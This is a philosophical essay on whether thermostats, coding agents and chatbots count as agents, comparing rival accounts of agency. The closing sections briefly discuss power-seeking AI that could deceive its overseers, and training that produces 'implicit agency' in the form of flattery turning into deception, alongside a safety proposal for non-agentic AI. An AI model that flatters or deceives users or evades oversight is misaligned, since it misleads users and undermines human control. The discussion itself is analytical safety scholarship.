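Many philosophers reject borderline consciousness because they cannot conceive of it. We can imagine that being a snail feels like something, or that it feels like nothing, but it is hard to imagine a state that only sort of feels like something. Schwitzgebel discusses two developed versions of this objection. Michael Antony holds that to grasp a vague concept such as baldness, we must be able to picture a series of cases whose parts or properties change gradually from clear non-instances to clear instances, such as men with less and less hair. He finds no such series for consciousness, because having a point of view already implies being conscious,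 and the size of a brain network is relevant only if a particular theory is correct. Jonathan Simon asks for a description of a borderline case that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline.

Functional accounts, which define agency by what a system does and how its parts work together, meet both demands. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines agency in AI systems this way, and explicitly not in terms of experience. The steps from code completion to an autonomous coding agent form the kind of series Antony asks for, and blind retrying fits the kind of description Simon asks for. The system reruns the model when the tests fail but gives it no information about the failure, so it does only part of what adaptively pursuing a goal involves. Because this definition of agency doesn't refer to experience, there is no further question about what it is like to be in between.

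The objection applies again if agency requires consciousness. Suppose that nothing can have a goal unless it can feel drawn towards something. A complete description of a coding system would then leave out whether it can feel this, which is what we most need to know, and we might have to conceive of a borderline experience to conceive of a borderline agent. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who insist on imagining such an experience have set themselves an impossible task, because they want to know what it is like to be in a state that there is not determinately anything it is like to be in. He compares them to someone who will not believe that a borderline shade of green exists until it matches a sample of definite green. He thinks our failure to imagine borderline experiences shows a limit of our concept of consciousness and does not show that they cannot exist.

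Even if Antony and Simon are right that consciousness has a sharp boundary, requiring consciousness for agency would not give agency one. The requirement would exclude every system that is not conscious, but the other conditions for agency would still be vague. For example, a man who switches off his alarm while barely awake may be definitely conscious even when it is unclear whether he meant to do it.

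## A thermostat, and whether agency depends on how a system is described

A room thermostat has the closed feedback loop that made step 4 of the coding series a plausible place for agency to begin. It measures the temperature, switches the heater on below the dial's setting and off above it, and then responds to the new temperature. An engineer can list every part and explain what it does, yet people still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame used to assess it, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. This would explain the disagreement without relying on missing evidence or vagueness.

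### Four conditions and two frames

Abel and colleagues start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and his co-authors and split the last one in two. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. A frame consists of four choices, each about how to apply one of these conditions. Here are a lenient and a strict frame for a thermostat set to 20°C.

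| Condition | Lenient frame | Strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall is a system of its own, with a temperature as input and a switch signal as output | The box is one part of a heating system that includes the heater and whoever sets the dial |
| Source of action | The variables are temperature, switch and heat, and the switch starts the heating | The variables include the dial and the designer's plans, and the heating traces back to them |
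| Goal | "Keep the room at 20°" is a goal because it predicts what the box does | It is not a goal, because a description of the parts predicts the same thing |
| Adaptation | Any change in output that follows a change in temperature counts | Only a change in the rule linking temperature to output counts |

The thermostat meets all four conditions on the lenient frame and none on the strict one. Failing one would be enough to disqualify it.

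To illustrate the boundary between agent and environment, Abel and colleagues use Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. They also rely on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which studies reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Suppose a program meets two situations equally often, and its only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the program can tell the situations apart, the correct values of the action are 1 and 0. If an earlier processing step merges them, and we count that step as part of the environment, the correct value is 0.5. A program that always predicts 0.5 is therefore exactly right if we count the merging step as part of the environment, but wrong if we count it as part of the program. A standard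 theorem guarantees it average earnings of 0.5 in the first case but only −0.5 in the second.

However, the program does the same thing and earns the same amount wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang's result shows that some important quantities depend on the boundary, but not that being an agent is one of them. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may differ from the other conditions, since moving it changes which system we are asking about.

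Barandiaran and colleagues would reject this first step. They require a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. They argue that relying on an observer to do this leads to a regress, because the observer is also an agent and would need a second observer to mark it off, and so on. A thermostat's casing is made in a factory, whereas a cell makes and repairs its own membrane. The thermostat therefore fails the original, stricter version of the condition however we describe it.

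### Goals that fit any behaviour

Abel and colleagues think every system with outputs can be described as having a goal. We can say that a broken thermostat whose output is stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, just as we can say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

A result from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goals from its behaviour, supports the same point. The method looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, under which the observed behaviour earns the highest possible total. If the rule gives every outcome zero, every behaviour earns a total of zero and is therefore optimal. The zero reward function therefore fits the working thermostat, the broken one and the rock equally well.

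Still, not every goal fits every system. If someone opens a window in January, the working thermostat will run the heater for longer and the broken one will not, which rules out "keep the room at 20°" as the broken one's goal. But no experiment could rule out "always output 20". We need another principle to dismiss goals like that as trivial, such as a preference for simple explanations. Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

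For adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so the question is what it is adaptive to. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article for engineers, gives an example close to the thermostat. A relay controller responds to any error with the same full-strength output. If that output is 10 units, it multiplies an error of 1 by ten and an error of 5 by two. An engineer whose list of basic policies contains only fixed multipliers will say the relay keeps switching policy, and so is adaptive. An engineer who adds the relay to the list will say it follows one policy throughout. The article calls every controller adaptive in some sense, but adds that once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures can determine how adaptive a controller is.

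### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test of this kind. On their definition, an agent is a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should start going left. The experimenter can then make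 the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse was choosing a direction to get the cheese, it should now stop responding to changes in the cheese's location. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally, such experiments correctly identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve.

A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not, because it no longer changes. The encyclopaedia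 article describes a similar contrast. When an experimenter reverses the sign of the input, a simple automatic controller starts to oscillate, while a human operator corrects for the reversal in less than half a second.

The result of the test depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine three people modelling a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. In this model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The second leaves out the blueprint, so the thermometer becomes the decision. The third leaves out the readings, so the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a choice of variables is in a sense a frame, and that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on it.

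Abel and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from this work that whether a system contains an agent at all can depend on which variables are chosen. The thermometer example doesn't quite support this, because all three models contain a decision and only its location changes. The thermostat example supports it better, though adding the designers changes the system being tested as well as the variables.

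### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in a footnote that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They propose looking instead at how a system transforms information, and they distinguish three classes. In the formulas, *I* is the input, *R* the output, *t* time and *ε* random noise.

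- Class I systems react without memory: *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*)*I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*). The multiplier *α* may drift over time but never depends on the input, so anyone who knows it can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise.
- Class II systems apply a fixed transformation *T*, which can discard information and draw on memory: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*).
- Class III systems change the transformation as they go: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, where *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). After each output, the rule *G* produces the transformation for the next input.

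Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They illustrate Class II with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, and Class III with a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. In their simulations, both respond to a regular wave with a delay, but only the Class III memristor responds differently from one cycle to the next.

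Kagan and colleagues have some trouble classifying the thermostat. They give classical on/off thermostats as examples of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as examples of Class II, although engineers ordinarily use "bang-bang" for any control that switches between fully on and fully off. Separating the two by memory doesn't solve the problem. A thermostat that switches on at 19° and off at 21° has to store whether it is on or off when the room is at 20°, while one with a single switching point does not, but even the simpler device doesn't fit the formula for Class I. If its heater is on, the room could be at 12° or 18°, and Kagan and colleagues list applying a threshold among the things a Class II transformation can do. The thermostat in their simulation fits Class I only because it switches at regular intervals whatever the input, which makes it more like a timer.

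This matters little for the thermostat, since neither class is high enough for agency. The line between Class II and Class III is a bigger problem. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because the equations that govern its changing resistance stay fixed, but so do the equations for the self-adjusting memristor. If we count *T*ₜ as part of a system's memory, any Class III system has a changing memory and a fixed rule, which is how they describe Class II. They could reply that the self-adjusting memristor's adjustments are slower than the changes in its resistance, but they would then have to say how slow is slow enough. Their classification therefore depends on a choice much like the one Abel and colleagues describe for adaptation.

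The same difficulty arises with a language model whose weights, the numbers set by training, no longer change. If the input is the whole conversation so far, the model applies the same transformation every time, which puts it in Class II. It is still in Class II if we count only the latest message as input and treat the earlier conversation as memory. But if we count the conversation so far as part of the transformation, each reply changes how the system will treat the next message. That puts it in Class III, provided *G* can also take account of the user's messages. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks in Class III. These networks carry a state from one step to the next and usually have fixed weights once trained, so a language model in a conversation seems to belong there just as much.

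Kenton and colleagues' test is easier to apply here. Suppose the calendar program starts entering every appointment an hour late, and the user tells the assistant. If the assistant then enters the haircut an hour early, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without any change in its weights. A program trained only to play one game usually can't do this, because there is no way to tell it that the controls have changed.

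### Relative but determinate

Even if Kagan and colleagues' classes depend on a frame, agency need not be merely a matter of perspective. Speed depends on a frame too, but people on a train and on the platform can agree that a passenger is walking at 5 km/h relative to the train. *Wigner's Frame* (2025) similarly argues that if quantum states are relative to whole reference frames, the same facts are presumably accessible to every observer within a frame. People who disagree about whether to call a thermostat an agent can likewise agree that it passes Kenton and colleagues' test only when its designers are included. The train example also weakens the regress argument, because the passenger has a speed relative to the train whether or not anybody measures it.

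A claim can therefore depend on a frame without being indeterminate. "The thermostat is an agent" may be incomplete in the way that "she is moving at 5 km/h" is, and become true or false once someone specifies the frame. But such a claim can still be indeterminate in two ways.

One problem is that the frame may be vague. Physicists can specify a frame exactly and convert speeds from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave a rigorous definition of their frames to later work. Two of the four decisions in a frame also concern what counts as "meaningful" pursuit of a goal or "meaningful" adaptation. Making these decisions is more like choosing what "agent" means than choosing where to measure from. Two people who disagree about whether blind retrying is adaptive may agree on the boundary and variables, and differ only over how much adaptation the word requires. Abel and colleagues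 expect agency to depend on the frame however it is defined. This is plausible for boundaries and variables, but a detailed enough definition could settle what counts as adaptation, as Kenton and colleagues' definition largely does.

There may also be nothing that determines which frame a speaker is using. If several frames are reasonable and give different answers, the unqualified statement that the thermostat is an agent may be neither true nor false. Supervaluationists say something similar about vague statements that are true on only some ways of making them precise. The statement that an adult human is an agent doesn't have this problem, because it is true on almost any reasonable frame.

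### What could settle the frame

The system itself might determine at least where its boundary lies. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. The idea is that half an animal is much rarer than a whole one. But soap bubbles have this property too, so the method would identify individual things without determining which of them are agents. Biehl applied it only to very simple simulated systems.

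A second candidate is predictive usefulness, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguishes three stances we can take towards a system. From the physical stance, we predict that a metal strip in the thermostat will bend as it cools. From the design stance, we predict that the thermostat will switch the heater on because it was built to do so below 20°. From the intentional stance, we treat it as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer, and predict that it will do what makes sense given that belief and desire. Dennett holds, roughly, that a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful one to take. Abel and colleagues suggest that this could become a principle for choosing frames.

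The principle gives sensible results in clear cases. It doesn't help us predict anything new to say that a rock wants to convince us that it is a rock, or that the broken thermostat is aiming at 20°. It helps a great deal to know that a coding agent working alone for six hours is trying to make the tests pass, because hardly anyone could predict its next command from its weights. The working thermostat is less clear. An engineer gains almost nothing from the intentional stance, but a householder who has never looked inside the box may find it the easiest way to predict when the heating will come on. If usefulness depends on who is predicting, Kagan and colleagues' worry about perspective is partly justified. We could answer it by always comparing the intentional stance with the same alternative, such as the best available explanation that mentions no goals. Usefulness would still come in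 degrees, which some researchers have tried to measure, and someone would have to decide how much is enough.

The evaluator's purpose is a third candidate, and probably the most practical one. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that represent their concerns, and say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often need to include the process that created the system. One of their examples is a proposed content recommender whose designers wanted to remove any incentive to change users' opinions, so they had it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. A causal diagram seemed to show that it was safe. But if engineers built the user model from data on past users, as they commonly do, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. Once the diagram includes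 this link, the system can be seen as influencing its users in a goal-directed way. An evaluator worried about manipulation therefore has a reason to include the link, while someone checking the software for crashes does not.

An evaluator's purpose can also show that a frame is mistaken. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions using the rewards that another component, the critic, predicts for them. Kenton and colleagues describe a model that treats only the critic as an agent. This model falsely implies that the system is not trying to influence its environment or its reward, so it is no use to an evaluator who wants to know what the system will try to change. Kenton and colleagues' test instead identifies two agents, and a coarser model with a single agent is also accurate. The evaluator's purpose rules out the critic-only model but may not determine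 which of the other two to use.

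## A chatbot, and the rival meanings of "agent"

Suppose a woman asks a language model to help her contest a parking fine. The model has no tools, so it can't search the web or send an email. It reads what she types and writes a letter, which she can post or throw away. When she closes the window, it keeps no record of the conversation. Most current chatbots can do more, but this simple kind is a useful test case because philosophers disagree about whether it is an agent. People who disagree about the thermostat may be using different frames, but the philosophers discussed here describe the chatbot in much the same way and disagree about what an agent has to be.

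### Agency as a profile

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, divides agency into five dimensions. A system's scores on all five make up its agency profile.

- Goal-directedness: a system has goals in a minimal sense if crediting it with them helps us predict, understand or control what it does. It scores higher if it represents possible outcomes and their value, and compares its options on that basis.
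- Autonomy: the system acts without someone else setting the action off. A high score also requires learning, so that the designer doesn't fix everything in advance.
- Efficacy: the system affects the world without another person carrying out the change.
- Planning: the system has learned that a step can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
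- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons.

On Dung's account, the chatbot has minimal goal-directedness, because we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by crediting it with the goal of predicting text accurately. It has no autonomy, because it does nothing until someone types, and no efficacy, because the woman has to post the letter. Reinforcement learning may have taught it some planning, but a chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations can't plan very far ahead. We would need more evidence to score it for intentionality.

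On this account, a system is an agent unless it fails on every dimension, so the chatbot is an agent, though it has little agency. We can't always rank it against other systems, because one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A bacterium, unlike the chatbot, moves by itself and affects its surroundings, but the chatbot may be able to plan, which a bacterium can't. If so, neither has more agency than the other.

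Dung's example of a pocket calculator is a problem for this verdict. He denies that a calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. The same seems true of a program that writes likely text on request. The chatbot might steer the woman back to her parking fine when she wanders off the subject, but keeping her on the subject would be a different goal from predicting text. Dung could reply that attributing goals is more useful with the language model, because nobody can predict its answers from its mechanism. But then the chatbot may count as an agent mainly because it is complicated.

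*Agency in Humans and AI*, by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, also uses profiles but ties the dimensions together more closely. The dimensions are seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Chai and Railton call these a functional kind because together they allow a system to pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. The system represents its situation and options, expects a certain value from each option, picks one, and learns when the result differs from its expectation. A sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place on the reef to settle scores low on the profile but is still an agent to some degree.

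Chai and Railton note that people don't usually call image classifiers or the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. By that standard the chatbot probably isn't an agent either. The obvious objection is that people do things with words. If a lawyer had written the same letter, we would say she had appealed to the council on her client's behalf, not made a prediction. The idea of a functional kind suggests a better reason for excluding the chatbot. It never finds out whether the council cancels the fine, so it can't learn from the result. It does get some feedback, though, and writes a calmer letter if the woman complains that the first one sounds too angry.

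### The same three conditions, with opposite results

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test language models against the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues set in 2009. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, because it makes its own parts, needs food to survive and steers itself towards that food.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't count the chatbot as an individual, because people and other machines keep it running. It is also unclear what the individual would be. It could be the numbers passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the program is doing. The chatbot also fails the condition about norms, because its standards come from outside. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce an error that engineers have defined, and nothing is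 at stake for the model if it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros think the chatbot partly meets the condition of being an active source of its interactions. A prompt starts it, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it has some influence on what it writes later. They conclude that it is an automaton that can hold a conversation, a "library-that-talks", rather than an autonomous agent.

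Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, use the same three conditions and conclude that chatbots are agents, at least minimal social ones. They argue that a conversation needs distinguishable participants, so a chatbot has enough individuality to be one of them. They also argue that a chatbot can follow norms and shape the conversation. Sparrow, for example, has 23 built-in rules for ethical conversation and adjusts its replies to them.

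Both pairs of philosophers could agree about everything the chatbot does and still disagree about what counts as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an agent has to make itself an individual and generate its own norms. Symons and Abumusab require only that it be distinguishable from others and regulate its behaviour by some norm, whoever wrote it.

One objection to the stricter reading is that people don't invent most of their norms either. Facal reports that Sebo warned at the IVADO symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that a person absorbs norms into a network of habits and maintains her identity by acting on them, while a chatbot has nothing comparable to maintain. That difference is real, but it settles the question only for someone who already thinks agency rests on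 self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that people who define the mind by how it processes representations can comfortably call language models agents.

The more lenient reading also has a problem. Symons and Abumusab say it begs the question to deny that we converse with chatbots on the grounds that only agents converse, but it seems equally question-begging to infer that something is an agent because we converse with it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the woman has a genuine experience of conversation, but think she supplies part of it herself, much as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

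### Whether to have a threshold

Symons and Abumusab also object to what they call threshold accounts, which draw a single sharp line between agents and everything else. The accounts they mainly target require mental states such as intentions or consciousness. Such accounts may exclude infants and dolphins, and they are of little help after an accident involving a self-driving car. To divide the blame between driver and developer, investigators need to know which decisions the software made and how capable it was in the circumstances. The same car may do well on a motorway and badly in a narrow street in Lisbon, where people expect drivers to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through. An investigator who holds a threshold account could reply that she can describe all this without calling the car an agent. Symons and Abumusab also set a threshold, though a much lower one, since a system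 has to meet the three conditions to count as even a minimal agent.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) responds to this proposal by defending a threshold that isn't modelled on adult humans. It starts from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its environment) and the environment itself. The agent's actions then change all three. An agent can also form goals that nobody gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying the stone on everything it finds.

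Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language models are not yet agents, mainly because people still prescribe what the models learn and how. But they think one earlier experiment came close. In 2023, researchers built a simulated town whose characters each ran on ChatGPT, with a paragraph describing the character and a growing record of what had happened to it. The characters made plans based on this record, and their actions added to it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a case can be made for calling the characters genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who built them did not claim this.

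This example makes their verdict harder to defend. The characters ran on the same sort of language model as the parking-fine chatbot and differed mainly in having a record. If a record is enough for agency, the chatbot could become an agent as soon as someone gave it one. If a record is not enough, because people trained the model and wrote the opening description, the characters shouldn't count as agents either.

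### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, requires much more of an agent, because he is interested in the kind of agency needed for moral responsibility. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires mental states that mean something to the agent and the ability to regard its actions as its own. A reading of 22°C means something to a thermometer's owner but nothing to the thermometer. A wrong reading is a malfunction rather than the kind of mistake a person makes when misjudging the temperature. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

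His title refers to how these models produce text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be only part of a word), and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose the letter begins "I am writing to", and the model gives "appeal" a probability of 0.7, "complain" 0.2 and "apologise" 0.1. There are several ways to pick:

- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest word, "appeal".
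- Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest words. With k = 2, it drops "apologise" and rescales the others to about 0.78 and 0.22.
- Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

With either kind of sampling, the same request can produce an appeal one time and a complaint the next. Keshet is surely right that this variation is mere randomness, and that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. An engineer can remove the variation by switching to greedy decoding, and it would be odd to think that this deprives the model of a power to choose.

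However, the argument leaves open whether anything like choice occurs earlier, when the model calculates the probabilities. "Appeal" is likely because the woman wrote that a tree hid the sign. If she had admitted to parking there on purpose, "apologise" might have been more likely. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if everything has a cause, would look for a response to reasons at this stage. Keshet replies that the model follows statistical correlations and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. But a statistical description of the model may be compatible with one in terms of reasons, just as a description of someone's neurons is compatible with saying she apologised because she was sorry. Keshet also argues, against functionalists, that behaving like a person doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists can agree, since they identify mental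 states by their causal roles inside the system as well as by behaviour.

Keshet's observation about promises is better evidence. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and, in another conversation, defend breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but we can expect a person confronted with what she said last week to defend it or take it back, which we can't expect of a chatbot that forgets every conversation.

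### Rival meanings and borderline cases

The table shows whether the chatbot counts as an agent under each account and which condition decides this. The last column gives a case that may be borderline even for someone who accepts that account.

| Account | Is the chatbot an agent? | Deciding condition | Possible borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Yes, with a low profile | Crediting it with a goal helps us predict it | A phone keyboard that suggests the next word |
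| Chai and Railton | Probably not | It only predicts | A chatbot that asks questions before answering |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Not an autonomous one | It generates neither itself nor its norms | A robot that replaces some of its own parts |
| Symons and Abumusab | Yes, a minimal social one | It takes part in conversation and follows norms | An automated telephone menu |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Not yet | Its goals don't grow out of a history of its own | A chatbot that keeps a few notes on each user |
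| Keshet | Not one that can be responsible | It has no commitments | A small child making a promise |

Much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "agent". Barandiaran, Almendros, Symons and Abumusab could all agree that the chatbot takes part in conversations, follows rules that its developers gave it, and does nothing to keep itself in existence. They would disagree mainly about which of these facts should decide whether it is called an agent. Keshet could also accept Dung's reason for calling the chatbot an agent, because he doesn't object to attributing beliefs and desires to a system in order to predict it. He only denies that this shows the system has commitments.

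Whatever they call the model, Keshet and a functionalist may still disagree about whether any of its states means something to the model itself. This dispute is about minds, and more evidence about how the model works might not settle it, because they also disagree about what the evidence would have to show.

Some philosophers would also deny that these are just different meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the idea that social convention could settle what language models are. If agency has a single underlying nature, the accounts are competing theories of it, and most of them are wrong. Dung defends his account by its usefulness, and says that readers can treat usefulness either as evidence that the account is true or as all we should want from it. The number of rival accounts gives some reason to doubt that agency has a single nature, but not a conclusive one, since people also disagreed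 about the nature of heat before physicists found out what it was.

Adopting one account of agency removes most of the doubt about whether the parking-fine chatbot is an agent. It clearly fails Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions and meets Symons and Abumusab's. It is closest to being borderline on Chai and Railton's account, because it is unclear whether writing a persuasive letter is only predicting. So the chatbot is mainly an example of the rival meanings of "agent". But nearly all the accounts have borderline cases elsewhere, and a small change to the chatbot can make it a borderline case too.

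On independence, Dung says that a mere tool stays inactive until someone specifically and intentionally activates it. Suppose the woman types "What should I do about the fine today?" every morning, then sets a timer to send the question for her, and then the chatbot's provider starts sending such questions for all its users by default. At each step the chatbot depends less on anyone's deliberate request, but it is hard to say when it begins to act by itself. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* scores a video recommender low to moderate on autonomy, one of the eight dimensions in its profile, because the recommender responds only to prompts but works without supervision. Dung would presumably say that a system which only responds to prompts lacks even minimal autonomy. The two profiles therefore use "autonomy" in slightly different senses, and each sense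 has unclear cases.

Planning raises a similar problem. The chatbot may put the woman's best argument first because it has learned that this makes a letter more likely to succeed, or because letters in its training data usually begin that way. Researchers might be able to find out which by studying the model, but they might also find something in between. Someone would then have to decide how sensitive to later results the chatbot must be to count as planning.

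### Asking about capacities instead

Sebo's proposal to ask about particular capacities offers a way around these disputes. Sebo had already argued in *Agency and Moral Status* (2017) that we need more than one conception of agency, because the traditional one counts most humans as agents but few other animals, if any. Asking about the chatbot's particular capacities gives different answers for different purposes.

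A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On the dominant view, this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but Dung lists several philosophers who think that some form of agency might be enough without consciousness. He doesn't commit to this view, but uses his dimensions to make it more precise. A system without preferences can't have interests based on agency, so minimal goal-directedness is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because the system's interests may not matter to the system. Planning could add interests in the distant future, such as an interest in staying alive. The ability to reflect on and endorse one's interests may be what makes them morally important.

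Autonomy and efficacy have little bearing on moral status. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy on Dung's account, yet nobody should conclude that they matter less. Likewise, we should not dismiss the chatbot's moral status because it waits for a prompt and needs someone else to post its letters. We should ask whether it feels anything, and perhaps whether it can endorse or reject its own goals.

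Autonomy and efficacy matter much more for the risk that an AI system might seek power. Dung argues that if a system needs people to start it and carry out its suggestions, they can stop helping when they notice that it is working against them. This protection is only partial, because the system might deceive them, or someone might use it to harm others. Crook is concerned with a different risk. People recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-started movements, so they may not be on their guard with a recommender system that has neither but is very good at keeping them watching. An assessment of that risk should cover how well the system learns and pursues its goal, and how easily users can tell that it has one.

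The main reply to Sebo is that some decisions need a yes or a no. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that we treat agents differently from machines. We rely on a machine and keep safeguards in case it fails, but we may trust an agent to understand why something is wrong. Symons and Abumusab argue against thresholds, but they accept that a system either is or is not morally responsible for what it does, even if it shares that responsibility with others.

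Sebo can accept much of this. Suppose the letter contains a false statement, the woman posts it without checking, and the council accuses her of fraud. Whether the chatbot bears any of the blame depends on whether it can understand reasons and answer for what it writes. Deciding whether it is an agent in general would not help settle that. If Keshet is right that it can't answer for anything, responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it.

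A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show that the property has a sharp boundary. A court has to find a driver reckless or not reckless, though some driving is borderline. It deals with those cases by adopting a standard of proof and deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt. The reply therefore shows that we sometimes need a rule for doubtful cases, but not that one concept of agency should supply it for every purpose.

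### A system designed not to be an agent

People might sometimes want to be sure that a system is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a powerful system that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. They name three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system). They argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its designers would leave out goal-directedness and greatly limit its affordances.

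Each pillar of this definition can come in degrees. A system can have more or fewer actions open to it, which is why we can speak of limiting them. It can also pursue a goal more or less persistently, and be more or less intelligent. So there could be borderline agents on this definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also admits that agentic behaviour might still arise in unexpected ways.

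The safety argument can still hold despite this vagueness if the system is far enough below the borderline range. Suppose goal-directedness becomes dangerous somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no fact determines exactly where. A system at 0.45 would be a borderline case, but one at 0.05 would be safe wherever in that range we put the threshold.

However, the margin may shrink as systems become more intelligent. Suppose that danger is goal-directedness multiplied by intelligence, and that any result above 3 is dangerous. With a goal-directedness of 0.05, a system with an intelligence of 10 scores 0.5, which is safe, but a system with an intelligence of 100 scores 5, which is dangerous. Only a system with no goal-directedness would be safe at every level of intelligence. If danger works anything like this, a wide margin is enough for a system of known intelligence, but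 a guarantee for every level of intelligence would need a sharp line between no goal-directedness and some.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical version of the safety argument. The argument relies on a property called consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world, only for how well its hypotheses explain the data. The system also learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals.

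Consequence invariance is a fairly sharp condition, but it applies to the training process and not to the finished system. LawZero argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers and nothing in the training encourages that. How much protection this gives depends on whether developers can meet those conditions in practice.

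The parking-fine chatbot shows why having no tools is not enough to rule out agency. Like Scientist AI, it has few affordances, but its developers trained it to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero warns that this training can produce "implicit agency", goal-seeking that nobody asked for, which may start as flattery and lead to deception. The chatbot might tell the woman that she has an excellent case because people like to hear that. Scientist AI should tell her the probability that her appeal will succeed, whether or not she likes it.

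Even so, Scientist AI might count as an agent on Dung's account. If a language model has the goal of predicting text accurately, Scientist AI presumably has the goal of predicting events accurately. Bengio's team could accept this without giving up the safety argument, since they are worried about a system that tries to change the world to achieve its goals. A safety case should name the kind of goal it rules out, because "not an agent" could mean too many things.

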